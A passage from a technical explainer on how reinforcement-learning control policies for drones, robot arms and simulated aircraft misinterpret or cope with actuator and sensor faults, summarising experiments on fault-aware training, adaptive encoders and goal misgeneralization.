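In the wind-or-actuator example, the policy's wrong explanation led it to raise the command by 50 per cent, which brought the vehicle closer to its target. But suppose the actuator is an electric motor weakened by overheating. The heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so 50 per cent more current produces 2.25 times the heat. The motor weakens further, the policy treats the new shortfall as a stronger headwind, and the command rises again. Controllers designed for faults may instead lower the command. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a study of power inverters, describes a conventional design that does this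 deliberately once it detects a degraded actuator.

Pushing harder also uses up *control authority*, the extra force or torque a machine can still apply. If a drone hovers at 60 per cent of its full thrust and its rotors weaken to 70 per cent of normal, it can still hover, but its spare thrust drops from 40 percentage points to 10. A policy that attributes the loss to a downdraught may carry on and wait for the air to calm, while the rotors stay weak. The next real downdraught could then make the drone sink even at full throttle. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes a similar trap for a simulated robot arm with very weak joints, where gravity pulls the arm down and the motors cannot lift it again. The safe action would have been to keep the arm out of that position.

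A false sensor reading can make a policy's corrections harmful. Suppose a drone's tilt sensor is off by 5 degrees, so that when it reads level, the drone is leaning backwards and drifts that way. A policy trained in wind may treat the drift as the effect of a headwind and lean forwards until the sensor reads 5 degrees. This levels the drone and stops the drift, so the mistake is harmless until the drone turns round. A real wind would still blow from the same direction, but the sensor's error turns with the drone. To lean into the supposed wind, the policy now tilts the drone backwards by 5 degrees on the sensor. The true tilt is 10 degrees, and the drone accelerates at about 1.7 m/s².

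Feedback from a faulty sensor can also make a machine shake. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, notes that a stabilizer may overcompensate for false readings and destabilize the machine. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in real drones flown with damaged propellers and conventional, untrained controllers. A damaged blade causes vibration, some of which gets through the filters into the measurements the controller responds to. With about 30 per cent of a blade gone, the rotor speeds consistently began to oscillate and the drone shot upwards out of control. A similar drone, whose controller relied less on the accelerometers, could hover with 55 per cent damage.

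The fourth danger is delay. OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game about running and jumping past obstacles. A jump can end in lava about five steps later, and the agent can't change where it lands once it is in mid-air. For a drone, the corresponding limit is height. Suppose a drone at 30 metres accelerates downwards at 3 m/s² while its policy waits out a supposed gust, and the right manoeuvre would accelerate it upwards at 2 m/s². After $t$ seconds of waiting, it has fallen $1.5t^2$ metres, and it falls another $2.25t^2$ metres before the manoeuvre can stop it. The total is 15 metres if the policy waits two seconds, but almost 34 metres if it waits three, so the drone would hit the ground.

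### An illustrative decision: gust or fault

A policy can't wait for certainty in such cases, so it matters how it weighs an unlikely disaster against a likely nuisance. The numbers here are invented. A strong gust has a prior probability of 1 per cent and a fault 0.01 per cent. The readings are 50 times likelier under the fault than under the gust, and nothing else could explain them. Then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{readings}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 50}{0.0001 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

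The gust is still the better explanation. Pressing on is the right response to a gust but carries a penalty of 1,000 if there is a fault. Backing off carries a penalty of 1 if there is only a gust and, for simplicity, no penalty if there is a fault.

| Action | Cost under a gust (probability 2/3) | Cost under a fault (probability 1/3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 0 | 1,000 | 333 |
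| Back off | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

Backing off is better by a factor of 500. It would be better at any fault probability above 1 in 1,001, so the decision would stay the same even if the readings slightly favoured the gust.

If training never included the fault, an ideal policy assigns an expected penalty of 0 to pressing on and 1 to backing off, regardless of the readings. A trained network may not calculate these values, but it also never received the 1,000 penalty for pressing on with the fault during training.

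In *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) measured the risk of acting on the best explanation alone. They simulated a robot arm whose joints had unknown friction and could break under too much torque. They estimated the friction from trial runs, then chose torques in two ways. Torques that were best for the single most probable friction led to very high costs, the level they associate with breakage, in 4.2 per cent of episodes. Torques chosen to minimise the expected cost over a sample of plausible frictions did so in 0.2 per cent. The second method produced fewer low-cost episodes (61 per cent, against 67 per cent), but its average cost was 31 per cent lower. It could account for the danger only because its sample included the dangerous frictions.

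### Why rare faults in training may teach little

Adding the fault to the simulator at its real frequency restores the missing penalty to the training score, but the policy may still not learn from it. If one episode in 10,000 contains a fault, about nine out of ten batches of 1,000 episodes contain none. In those batches, backing off only loses points, so each update pushes the policy towards pressing on. The occasional batch with a fault pushes it strongly towards backing off, so learning depends on a few rare batches.

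Much more common breakages can cause the same problem. In the robot-arm study, Paul and colleagues gave some settings of one joint a 5 per cent chance of breaking it. Two standard learning algorithms solved the task when the joint couldn't break, but with the risk added they quickly settled on a poor solution and were still stuck there after 10,000 simulated trials. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) reports a similar result for a simulated four-legged robot that had a 5 per cent chance of damage above a certain speed. Ordinary training produced policies that ran too fast, and their expected return fell as they sped up. When the simulator raised the chance of damage to between 30 and 70 per cent during training, the policies eventually did well under the true 5 per cent. These policies had to avoid causing damage, which is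 easier than recognising a hidden fault.

A fault can also be common enough in training while the right response to it is rare. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models playing a text puzzle. A key normally opens a chest four times in five, but in 5 per cent of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After $k$ failures of the key, the probability of a changed lock is

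$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k},$$

which gives 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. On the last attempt, the key wins with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the player should switch once $\pi$ passes about 44 per cent, after the second failure.

The models learned first from recorded games and then by reinforcement learning. When switching from the key to the hammer after two failures made up 1 in 23 decisions in the recorded games, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. When it made up at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did, although locks changed as often as before. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle and learns about the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. Runs with about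 35 such successes had an even chance of learning the switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it where none had before. A text puzzle has no momentum or vibration, but a robot's training could fail for the same reason if the policy almost never tries the manoeuvre that saves a broken machine.

Engineers make faults more frequent in training or introduce them gradually. *FT-WBC* (2026), on legged robots with arms, reports that sampling motor strength uniformly produces too few near-total failures, so it samples more of them. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* starts with partial losses of power and makes them worse as the robot learns to cope. Each fault occurs at a random moment in the episode. A more general approach is to look for conditions the current policy handles badly. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive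 Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict these conditions without running the policy in every condition.

Frequent faults in training also change the prior. Suppose the simulator produces faults as often as gusts, and some readings are 500 times more likely under a gust. Continuing then has an expected loss of about 2, compared with about 0.02 under the true frequencies, where continuing is clearly right. The policy therefore backs off and performs worse in a harmless gust, which may be acceptable given the stakes in this example.

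### Wrong beliefs, lost skills and wrong goals

A policy that misattributes a fault keeps its skills and still pursues the task it was trained for, but its *belief*, meaning here whatever internal estimate it acts on, is wrong. This may have happened in the simulated Cessna when 300 kg of cargo slid to the back of the cabin. The controller held the nose at a steady but wrong angle and had trouble descending. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* suggests that the controller had learned to associate the elevator deflection it now needed with steep dives. This is a guess based on the aircraft's behaviour, since nobody looked inside the network.

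Loss of competence, as in the uncontrolled extrapolation described earlier, looks different: the machine may thrash about or freeze.

In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them for something other than the intended task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun. Agents trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right were then tested on levels where it was elsewhere. They avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Their model of the level's physics was accurate enough to get them there, and a better one would not have made them collect the coin. By contrast, a drone that mistakes a weak motor for wind still flies toward its waypoint, and a correct estimate of the motor would help it get there.

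Goal misgeneralization and a false belief can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy's goal has misgeneralized if its reward is low and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like an arbitrary rule. A policy acting skilfully on a false belief could also meet that definition. An investigator can distinguish the two by changing the policy's internal estimate and watching whether its behaviour recovers, but only if the policy has an estimate that the investigator can find.

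Both problems arise because the coin and the end of the level, or a sagging leg and a heavy load, occur together in training. Varied training helps if it separates them. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the agents' mistakes, which is an encouraging counterexample to the failures with rare breakages. But 2 per cent is 200 times the frequency of the fault in the gust example, and reaching a coin in a new place requires no new skill.

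### Why the usual signs of health can mislead

A seriously damaged system can still score well because feedback is designed to cancel disturbances. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that this makes a fault's effects less visible and the fault harder to detect. When van Beers and colleagues tested the drones with damaged propellers, 10 per cent blade damage hardly affected the flight path, but at 15 per cent they sometimes saw a loss of control in demanding conditions. A score based on following the path would have stayed high until shortly before the drone became unstable.

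Smoothness is even weaker evidence that a command is right, because designers often build it in. The Cessna's attitude controller can change each command by at most a hundredth of the actuator's limits per step, and the reward for the drone in *MAVEN* penalises abrupt changes. A wrong command can therefore build up as gradually as a right one. The Cessna controller also receives its own commands as input instead of the measured positions of the control surfaces. When the rudder jammed, the controller kept commanding it to move the other way, with no effect.

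Many learning algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that estimates the future return from the current situation. A high estimate doesn't show that all is well, because the critic learned from the same episodes as the policy. If a fault produces readings like those of a gust, the critic will tend to predict the return that usually follows a gust. Its estimate may not even reflect what the policy is doing. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic had linked reward to a location, while the policy had learned to move right.

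Comparing several critics gives some warning, but perhaps too late. OATML trained five agents and used the disagreement between their value estimates to predict falls into lava. For agents trained on only ten levels, disagreement improved predictions one step ahead but helped less ten steps ahead. It helped even less for agents trained on 200 levels. Since a jump can take five steps to land, a warning one step ahead comes when the agent is already in the air.

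### Acting cautiously or asking for help

One proposal is to make agents recognise unfamiliar situations and then hand over to someone who knows better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent choosing between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Without other information, the agent can't tell which is which, and trying one may be irreversible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) likewise holds that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety on its own.

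When the current state is unlike those it has experienced, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks a mentor what to do. Otherwise, it relies on what it has learned. They prove that its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink to zero over time, even when some errors are irreversible. This is a strong result because most learning theory assumes an agent can always recover from its mistakes.

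The proof assumes that the agent can judge how similar two states are and that advice about one state carries over to similar ones. A component fault can make the second assumption false. A weak motor can change the right command even when the drone's position, speed and tilt are all familiar, so an agent that compares only those measurements has no reason to ask for advice. Including recent history in the comparison could reveal the difference, but it adds many dimensions, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With the 12 numbers that describe a drone's position, velocity, attitude and rotation, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times as many steps. Real systems may do far better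 than this worst-case bound, but the theorem guarantees little about a short flight.

Help also has to arrive in time. The falling drone in the earlier calculation had less than three seconds, leaving a person very little time to notice a request, understand it and take over. Until someone takes over, the policy needs a safe action of its own. A robot arm on a factory floor can often stop, and a walking robot may be able to sit down, but an aircraft in flight has no neutral "stop" action. If backing off also carries a penalty of 1,000 under the fault, its expected penalty in the gust example rises to 334, and pressing on becomes very slightly better.

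Planning for the worst isn't always safer either. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) tested controllers that try out candidate actions in several randomized copies of a simulator before acting. In a pushing task, the controller that judged each action by its worst outcome generally did worst, and adding more copies made it worse still. The one that judged by the best outcome did best. The paper attributes this to pessimism shrinking the region from which the search can find a good solution. The result shows that a pessimistic rule can make a controller fail at its task, but it offers little direct evidence about faults because the task involved no broken parts.

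For an aircraft, the cautious action may depend on the fault. When ice built up on the simulated Cessna, the controller completed its climb, but the separate automatic throttle could not make up for the extra drag and the aircraft lost 13 per cent of its speed. Giving up the climb would have been the cautious choice. But if the elevator is gradually failing near the ground, it might be better to climb while it still works. The policy would therefore need to detect more than the presence of a fault to choose between these actions.

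## Simulation tests with faults beyond the training range

Engineers can weaken one rotor of a simulated drone, fly it through a hundred courses, and then repeat the same courses with a different policy. Everything else stays the same, so a large difference in the results must come from the policy. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a tool for such tests on jointed robots. It can shut down a motor, loosen a joint, make a sensor reading drift or disable the gripper at any chosen moment. But a simulated fault has only the effects programmed into it, and a count of crashes doesn't show what the policy had inferred beforehand.

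### A larger fault and a new kind of fault

A rotor at 40 per cent of its normal thrust is a *larger fault* for a policy trained on rotors at 50 to 90 per cent. In the formula $u^{\text{applied}} = s\,u + \delta$, only the scale $s$ is outside its training range. A policy that has learned how the right command changes as $s$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 may be able to extend that trend to 0.4.

A *new kind of fault* changes something that training kept fixed, such as the offset $\delta$. The policy has no trend from training to extrapolate to such a fault, so success against larger faults is only weak evidence that it can handle new kinds. A jammed rudder is a new kind of fault only if training did not include jams, as when the policy was trained only in varied winds.

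### A drone with one weak rotor

Zhou and colleagues tested larger faults. Their adaptive policy relies on a *context encoder*, the network that turns recent flight data into an estimate of the hidden conditions. Each control step gives the encoder one record, consisting of the observation, the command, the reward and the next observation. From each record, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$ for each of six numbers, $z$, that summarise the drone's condition. It then multiplies these bell curves together:

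$$q(z \mid c_1,\dots,c_N) \;\propto\; \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2),$$

where $c_n$ is the $n$th record. The policy receives $z$ along with the current observation. As in VariBAD, other networks use $z$ during training to make predictions, here of the drone's next movement and reward. A further term in the training score discourages the encoder from giving every drone the same $z$.

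For the fault tests, the policy trained on 20 versions of the drone. In each version, one of the four rotors had lost 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of its maximum thrust. The simulator ran 4,096 copies of each version at once, and training took 53 minutes.

Zhou and colleagues compared this policy with an ordinary one trained only on a healthy drone, and with a domain-randomized one trained on thrust losses from 0 to 50 per cent. They also tried an older type of encoder. Each policy flew 100 random tracks of five waypoints at each level of loss.

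| Policy | Success at 30% loss | At 45% | At 60% (outside training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 11% | 0% |
| Domain-randomized | Above 96% | Above 96% | 31% |
| Adaptive, with either encoder | Near 100% | Near 100% | Above 70% |

The domain-randomized policy was almost perfect at 45 per cent loss but failed on most tracks at 60 per cent. This is strong evidence that good results inside the training range can end abruptly outside it. It isn't good evidence of misattribution, because the policy had no memory beyond its previous command and so could not identify which rotor was weak, or how weak. It had learned a single compromise for all the training conditions, which usually failed at 60 per cent.

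The drone also had less thrust. At full throttle, the healthy drone can lift 3.5 times its own weight, so each rotor can lift 0.875 of the weight. To hover without turning, the drone needs each rotor to lift a quarter of its weight. A rotor with a 60 per cent loss can still lift 0.35 of the weight, which leaves little to spare for sharp turns. Past a loss of about 71 per cent, it can't lift its quarter. Some of the adaptive policies' failures at 60 per cent may therefore have been on tracks that no policy could have flown. The comparison did not include a policy trained specifically for that loss, which would have helped to show whether this was the case.

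### Heavier drones and real flights

Zhou and colleagues did train such specialists for a test with drones of different masses. Each specialist trained on a single mass, while the adaptive and domain-randomized policies trained on masses from 250 to 500 g. The test track had one very sharp turn. The table gives flight times in seconds.

| Policy | 260 g | 330 g | 440 g | 550 g (outside training) |
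|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that mass | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 2.12 |
| Adaptive | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| Domain-randomized | 2.63 | 2.53 | 1.85 | 3.07 |
| Specialist for 330 g | 2.12 | 1.67 | 1.90 | Crashed |

The adaptive policy lost almost no performance at 550 g, 10 per cent above its training range. The domain-randomized policy also completed the course at that mass, but slowly. All three specialists for lighter drones crashed at 550 g, while the 550 g specialist flew every lighter drone safely but lost time. Flying a heavy drone with a policy trained for a lighter one was therefore more dangerous in these tests than the reverse.

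Zhou and colleagues raised a real drone's mass from 330 to 440 and then 550 g by attaching magnets while it hovered between runs of the same seven-waypoint course. Each run took between 1 and 8 per cent longer than in simulation. The mass did not change during a manoeuvre.

The real thrust tests used a smaller propeller on one rotor, which cut that rotor's thrust at hover by about 30, 45 or 70 per cent. The weak rotor's position varied between sets of trials. At each level the drone flew a 5-waypoint course and a 13-waypoint course, and it completed all of them with only a small loss of speed. The 70 per cent loss was well outside the training range, so this result is a counterexample to the idea that adaptive policies collapse at the edge of that range. But the drone made only two flights at that level, and a policy with a true success rate of 70 per cent would complete both about half the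 time. The smaller propeller was also intact and therefore balanced, so the tests did not reproduce the vibration caused by a chipped propeller, which upset the conventional controllers that van Beers and colleagues tested.

All these faults were larger versions of a familiar one, a single weak rotor. Zhou and colleagues do not describe any test in which the thrust loss began in flight, and their encoder could find that harder. When it multiplies the bell curves, the variance $\sigma^2$ and mean $\mu$ of each number in $z$ become

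$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{n} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

Each extra record narrows the spread of the combined estimate, even when the records contradict each other. As an invented example, suppose 64 records from before a break give a value of 1 and 64 from after it give 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is 2, with a standard deviation of only 0.09, although none of the records gives 2. The encoder could avoid this by assigning large variances to unfamiliar records, but its training does not require it to. In training, it used a store of 256 records. If the store on the real drone is the same size, clearing out the records from before the break takes about 2.6 seconds at 100 commands a second.

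### When training on faults lowers the score

Including a fault in training doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) tested three standard simulated robots: HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner), Ant (four-legged) and Humanoid. They weakened the actuators to 40–90 per cent of normal or added a constant offset to the commands. They also increased body mass by 20–60 per cent and joint damping, which resists movement, by 20–120 per cent. Ground friction ranged from a tenth of normal to twice normal.

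The plain policy was trained without faults. The robust policy used the same type of network but was trained with a fault in 80 per cent of episodes. The simulator applied weak actuators, delayed commands, extra mass, extra damping or altered friction, and drew the severity from the same ranges used in the tests.

A third policy was more like the adaptive policies described earlier. A separate network estimated the fault's type and severity from recent history, and the policy acted on that estimate. Both the network and the policy had learned from simulations labelled with the true fault. Jayasinghe and colleagues compared all these policies with their own method, which adds a correction to the plain policy's commands.

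The table shows how each method's average score over 30 runs differed from the plain policy's, at one moderate severity of each fault.

| Robot and fault | Robust policy | Policy that estimates the fault | Plain policy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak actuators | −14% | +109% | +100% |
| HalfCheetah, extra damping | −31% | +73% | +47% |
| HalfCheetah, extra friction | +3% | −2% | +63% |
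| Ant, weak actuators | +16% | −31% | +24% |
| Ant, extra damping | +5% | −12% | +24% |
| Ant, extra friction | −7% | −42% | +20% |
| Humanoid, weak actuators | +42% | −30% | +71% |
| Humanoid, extra damping | +25% | −23% | +51% |
| Humanoid, extra friction | +32% | −17% | +79% |

The robust policy did worse than the plain one in three of the nine conditions, although it had trained at these severities. On HalfCheetah, the gap with extra damping was larger than the typical variation between runs, and the gap with weak actuators was slightly smaller than that variation. The gap on Ant was small enough to be chance. On Humanoid, training with faults helped in every condition.

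Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute the losses to a known trade-off, in which a policy that must cope with many disturbances becomes less sensitive to any particular one. Like the domain-randomized drone policy, this one had no memory it could use to tell the faults apart. It may also have needed more training because its task was harder, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

The policy that estimated the fault scored highest of all against weak actuators and extra damping on HalfCheetah, but below the plain policy in every test on Ant and Humanoid. Its estimator was trained on a fixed set of recorded runs, whereas the adaptation module in RMA was trained on a robot that was walking using the module's own imperfect estimates. An estimator trained only on recorded runs may do badly once its errors change how the robot moves. This is only a possible explanation, because Jayasinghe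 and colleagues do not report how accurate the estimates were.

These scores mainly reward fast forward movement, so they can miss dangerous behaviour. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, for example, links unsafe gaits to wrongly set training ranges.

### A correction that does not identify the fault

The correction that Jayasinghe and colleagues add makes no attempt to work out what has broken. Before deployment, they record the joint positions and speeds of the healthy robot as it runs. Later, at each moment, the program finds the matching point in the recorded stride and calculates

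$$r = \dot e + \Lambda e,$$

where $e$ is the gap between the recorded and actual joint positions, $\dot e$ is the gap in speeds, and $\Lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. It adds a correction to the frozen policy's command,

$$a = a_{\text{policy}} + g\,W\Phi.$$

Here $\Phi$ is a list of 2,500 signals, each a fixed random mixture of the joint measurements, smoothed over time. The weights $W$ change as the robot moves, in the direction that should reduce $r$. Some change quickly to deal with passing disturbances, and others slowly for lasting ones. The factor $g$, which controls the correction's strength, rises when the robot's running average reward has dropped and otherwise decays towards zero. The program also blocks any correction that points against the policy's own command.

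Jayasinghe and colleagues report gains under moderate faults of about 66 per cent on HalfCheetah and 53 per cent on Humanoid, although the Humanoid gain appears somewhat larger in their separate scores. Without a fault, the correction changed HalfCheetah's score by less than half a per cent. The method needs a continuous measure of reward, which a simulator computes automatically but a real robot would have to obtain from its own sensors.

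The correction is also based on the assumption that the healthy stride is still the right target. That assumption is reasonable when a weak motor makes a leg lag behind, but poor when the robot has to shift its weight or shorten its steps to stay upright. On Ant and Humanoid, the correction helped against mild and moderate faults, but at some of the highest severities the robots did worse with it than without it. Jayasinghe and colleagues link the failures on Humanoid to loss of balance and coordination. They limited the weak actuators and extra damping on Humanoid to the hips, knees and ankles, because similar faults throughout the body made it collapse almost immediately with or without the correction.

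### New kinds of fault

*CAPABLE* directly tests new kinds of fault on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. A large pre-trained policy with frozen weights moves the arm based on camera images and a written instruction. A smaller policy, trained by reinforcement learning, adds limited corrections. Its encoder compares commands with actual movement over the last 16 steps and applies the same weights to every joint, so what it learns from a stalled wrist can also apply to a stalled elbow.

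The smaller policy trained only with joints locked for the whole episode, and only four of the seven joints were ever locked. The tests applied six types of fault to a fifth joint, which had never failed in training. For comparison, another policy had an encoder of similar size that processed all the joints together. The table gives success rates averaged over 28 tasks. The healthy arm succeeded in 91.4 per cent of runs without correction.

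| Fault in the untrained joint | No correction | Encoder shared between joints | Single encoder for all joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked throughout | 24.8% | 59.3% | 41.9% |
| Locks partway through | 50.4% | 72.4% | 61.5% |
| Extra damping | 45.8% | 67.8% | 55.6% |
| Extra friction | 40.6% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| Partial loss of strength | 44.2% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Restricted range of movement | 32.7% | 48.2% | 54.7% |

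Both encoders improved the average result for every type of fault, which is evidence that a new kind of fault does not always defeat a trained policy. The size of the improvement varied by fault. With the shared encoder, the arm regained about half of its lost success on the first four faults, 38 per cent on partial loss of strength, and only 26 per cent on restricted movement.

According to the paper, damping and friction suppress movement much as a lock does. A weakened joint moves less than normal, and a restricted one moves normally until it reaches its limit. By this account, success depends on how closely the new fault's measurements resemble those of a fault in training. The resemblance helps when the same kind of correction suits both faults. The theory of misattribution concerns faults whose measurements look alike but whose right responses differ.

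A policy can also fail under a new kind of fault even when its inputs specify exactly what has broken. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* trained policies for a small simulated aircraft with ailerons or a rudder jammed at up to half of full deflection. Some jams were present from the start and others began at a random moment. The policies always received accurate information about whether each surface had jammed and at what angle.

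The new fault was "flutter", in which a surface jumped from one stuck position to another for up to ten seconds, holding each for 0.2 to 1 second. At any instant it looked like an ordinary jam, usually within the range of angles seen in training. With an ordinary network, the aircraft's largest distance from its path during rudder faults averaged 11.6 metres with fixed jams and 79.4 metres with flutter. The worst case over the test episodes rose from 36.8 to 159.9 metres.

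The policy had the correct explanation at every moment, so this was not misattribution. It had not learned how to respond when the explanation kept changing. Training episodes also ended once the aircraft was 25 metres off course, so the policy had no training beyond that distance. The aircraft got back to the path after the rudder returned to normal.

Two other designs used the fault information to adjust the network's internal calculations instead of treating it as extra input. They kept the worst error below 30 metres, but a slightly different-sized version of one of them strayed more than 150 metres. Architecture can therefore matter as much as the range of training, though its effect is not predictable.

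### Faults that begin during a run

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) instantly changed the joint limits or body mass of a simulated four-legged robot in the middle of an episode. Their estimator found the new values within 0.4 seconds. Its training data covered robots with different joint limits and body masses, but each robot's configuration stayed fixed throughout a recording.

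The estimator responds quickly because it uses only the last 20 time steps, so 0.4 seconds after a change, it no longer uses any measurements from before it. An ideal policy that assumes fixed conditions would keep using those old measurements, so a short memory can be an advantage when something breaks. However, the estimates were most accurate with about 50 steps. *CAPABLE*'s encoder also has a short memory, and the arm coped about as well with a joint that locked partway through as with one locked from the start. A fault that starts unexpectedly is therefore not necessarily a serious obstacle if the policy can already handle that type of fault.

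In *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation*, Brito and McNamee (2025) repeatedly changed the actuator strength of a simulated two-legged walker over 800 episodes. The original policy had trained without such changes, so the experiment doesn't test domain randomization. A separate network, trained to predict the healthy walker's next state, was less accurate while the actuators were altered, and a small correcting program used its errors to recover much of the lost performance. The errors therefore provided a warning signal that the original policy didn't use. In a simpler simulation, the correction briefly pushed the wrong way after the disturbance ended, which could be a problem with intermittent faults.

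After a period of normal running, Jayasinghe and colleagues introduced a structural disturbance outside the training range. The scores of both the robust policy and the fault-estimating policy dropped sharply and stayed low, while the plain policy with their correction recovered much of its normal performance.

This experiment comes closer than the others here to the failure that the theory predicts. The estimator had learned to assign every history to one of the fault types from training, so it would have had to classify the new disturbance as one of them. That misclassification may not have caused the collapse, because the robust policy made no such estimate and collapsed too.

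## Simulation studies that add faults to training

If a policy fails because its training left out faults such as weak motors and jammed rudders, engineers can add those faults to training. The faults then have a prior probability above zero, and the policy can learn to respond to them correctly. Engineers have tried this on simulated walking robots, robot hands and aircraft, often with good results. They still have to choose which faults to include and how to introduce them, and the policy may later encounter a fault that nobody anticipated.

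### Walking with a weak leg

In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to keep walking when one leg loses power. At the start of each episode, the simulator picked a leg at random and multiplied its actuator output by a number $k$, where $k = 1$ is a healthy leg and $k = 0$ a dead one. The policy had no memory, and its inputs did not identify the weak leg.

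A policy trained with $k$ simply drawn at random between 0 and 1.5 did worse than one trained without faults, both on a healthy robot and on one with a leg at half strength or less. The robust policy that Jayasinghe and colleagues tested had similar trouble on some robots.

Okamoto and colleagues therefore used a *curriculum*, a schedule that changes the difficulty of the task during training. Training began with a dead leg. Whenever the robot's average score over a batch of episodes passed a threshold, the program raised $k$ by 0.01, which restored some of the leg's strength, and made that average the new threshold. Robots trained this way scored higher on average and walked farther than those trained without faults, with plain randomization, or with schedules that changed $k$ at a fixed rate.

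Most curricula run from easy to hard. When Okamoto and colleagues tried that order, the trained robots fell even when the leg had most of its strength. They suspected that ending training with a leg that had no strength had worsened the walking learned earlier. Keeping $k$ above 0.5 throughout training raised the scores of the easy-to-hard schedules, which supports this explanation.

Newer studies have not agreed that training should start with hard faults. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains on mild faults before severe ones. Its faults begin mid-episode, whereas Okamoto and colleagues' robot had the same weak leg throughout the episode. In the later *CAPABLE* study, a robot arm that practiced with locked joints transferred what it learned to other faults.

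### Programs that search for damaging faults

Another early approach concentrates training on the damage the current policy handles worst. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* on a three-fingered robot hand that turns a valve and on a four-legged robot. A broken joint froze at a random angle, and its sensor returned zero.

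The adversary is a simple search that breaks each joint in turn, keeps the break that lowers the policy's performance most, and then finds the second joint whose loss does the most additional harm. The policy trains with both joints broken for a set number of episodes, and then the search repeats. The hand has nine joints, so finding a damaging pair takes fewer than 20 tests, compared with 36 for trying every pair. The search can miss the worst pair, but training does not require the worst one, only one that is hard enough.

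In simulation and on a physical hand, the policy trained with faults turned the valve with most pairs of joints broken, while an ordinary policy mostly failed. But the policy also received a list of the broken joints, and training without that list never produced a successful policy. The method doesn't teach the robot to detect faults, so a working robot would need a separate diagnostic program to supply the list.

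Koopman and Zammit-Mangion, in *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, trained the adversary as well. Their policy, the "Angel", flies a simulated Airbus A320 using the elevator and thrust. A second policy, the "Gremlin", adds an error of up to 10 degrees in either direction to the reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls (loses lift), and the Gremlin earns its reward.

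They then put the aircraft into a stall and compared the Angel's recovery with that of a version trained without the Gremlin. With a correct sensor, that version brought the angle below 15 degrees in about half a second on average and always regained its target airspeed. Constant or random sensor errors made little difference. But when the false reading drifted steadily up or down, the angle stayed above 15 degrees for about 35 seconds of a two-minute run, and the aircraft never regained its target speed. In one example it stalled a second time.

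The version trained with the Gremlin performed about equally well with and without the sensor faults. It could do so because it also received airspeed, altitude, attitude and other measurements, which together reveal a false angle of attack. The version trained without the Gremlin had the same information and a memory, but its training did not teach it to discount the sensor's readings. Its behavior is consistent with misattribution, since a slow drift in the readings looks like a real change in the angle, though nobody measured what the policy had inferred. The tests falsified the same sensor as the Gremlin had, so they show that training helps against a fault it includes but provide little evidence about other faults.

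### Flying with a damaged wing

Wing damage changes many properties of an aircraft at once. In *Transformer-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Giral, Gómez and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for such damage in two stages, much like the two phases of Rapid Motor Adaptation.

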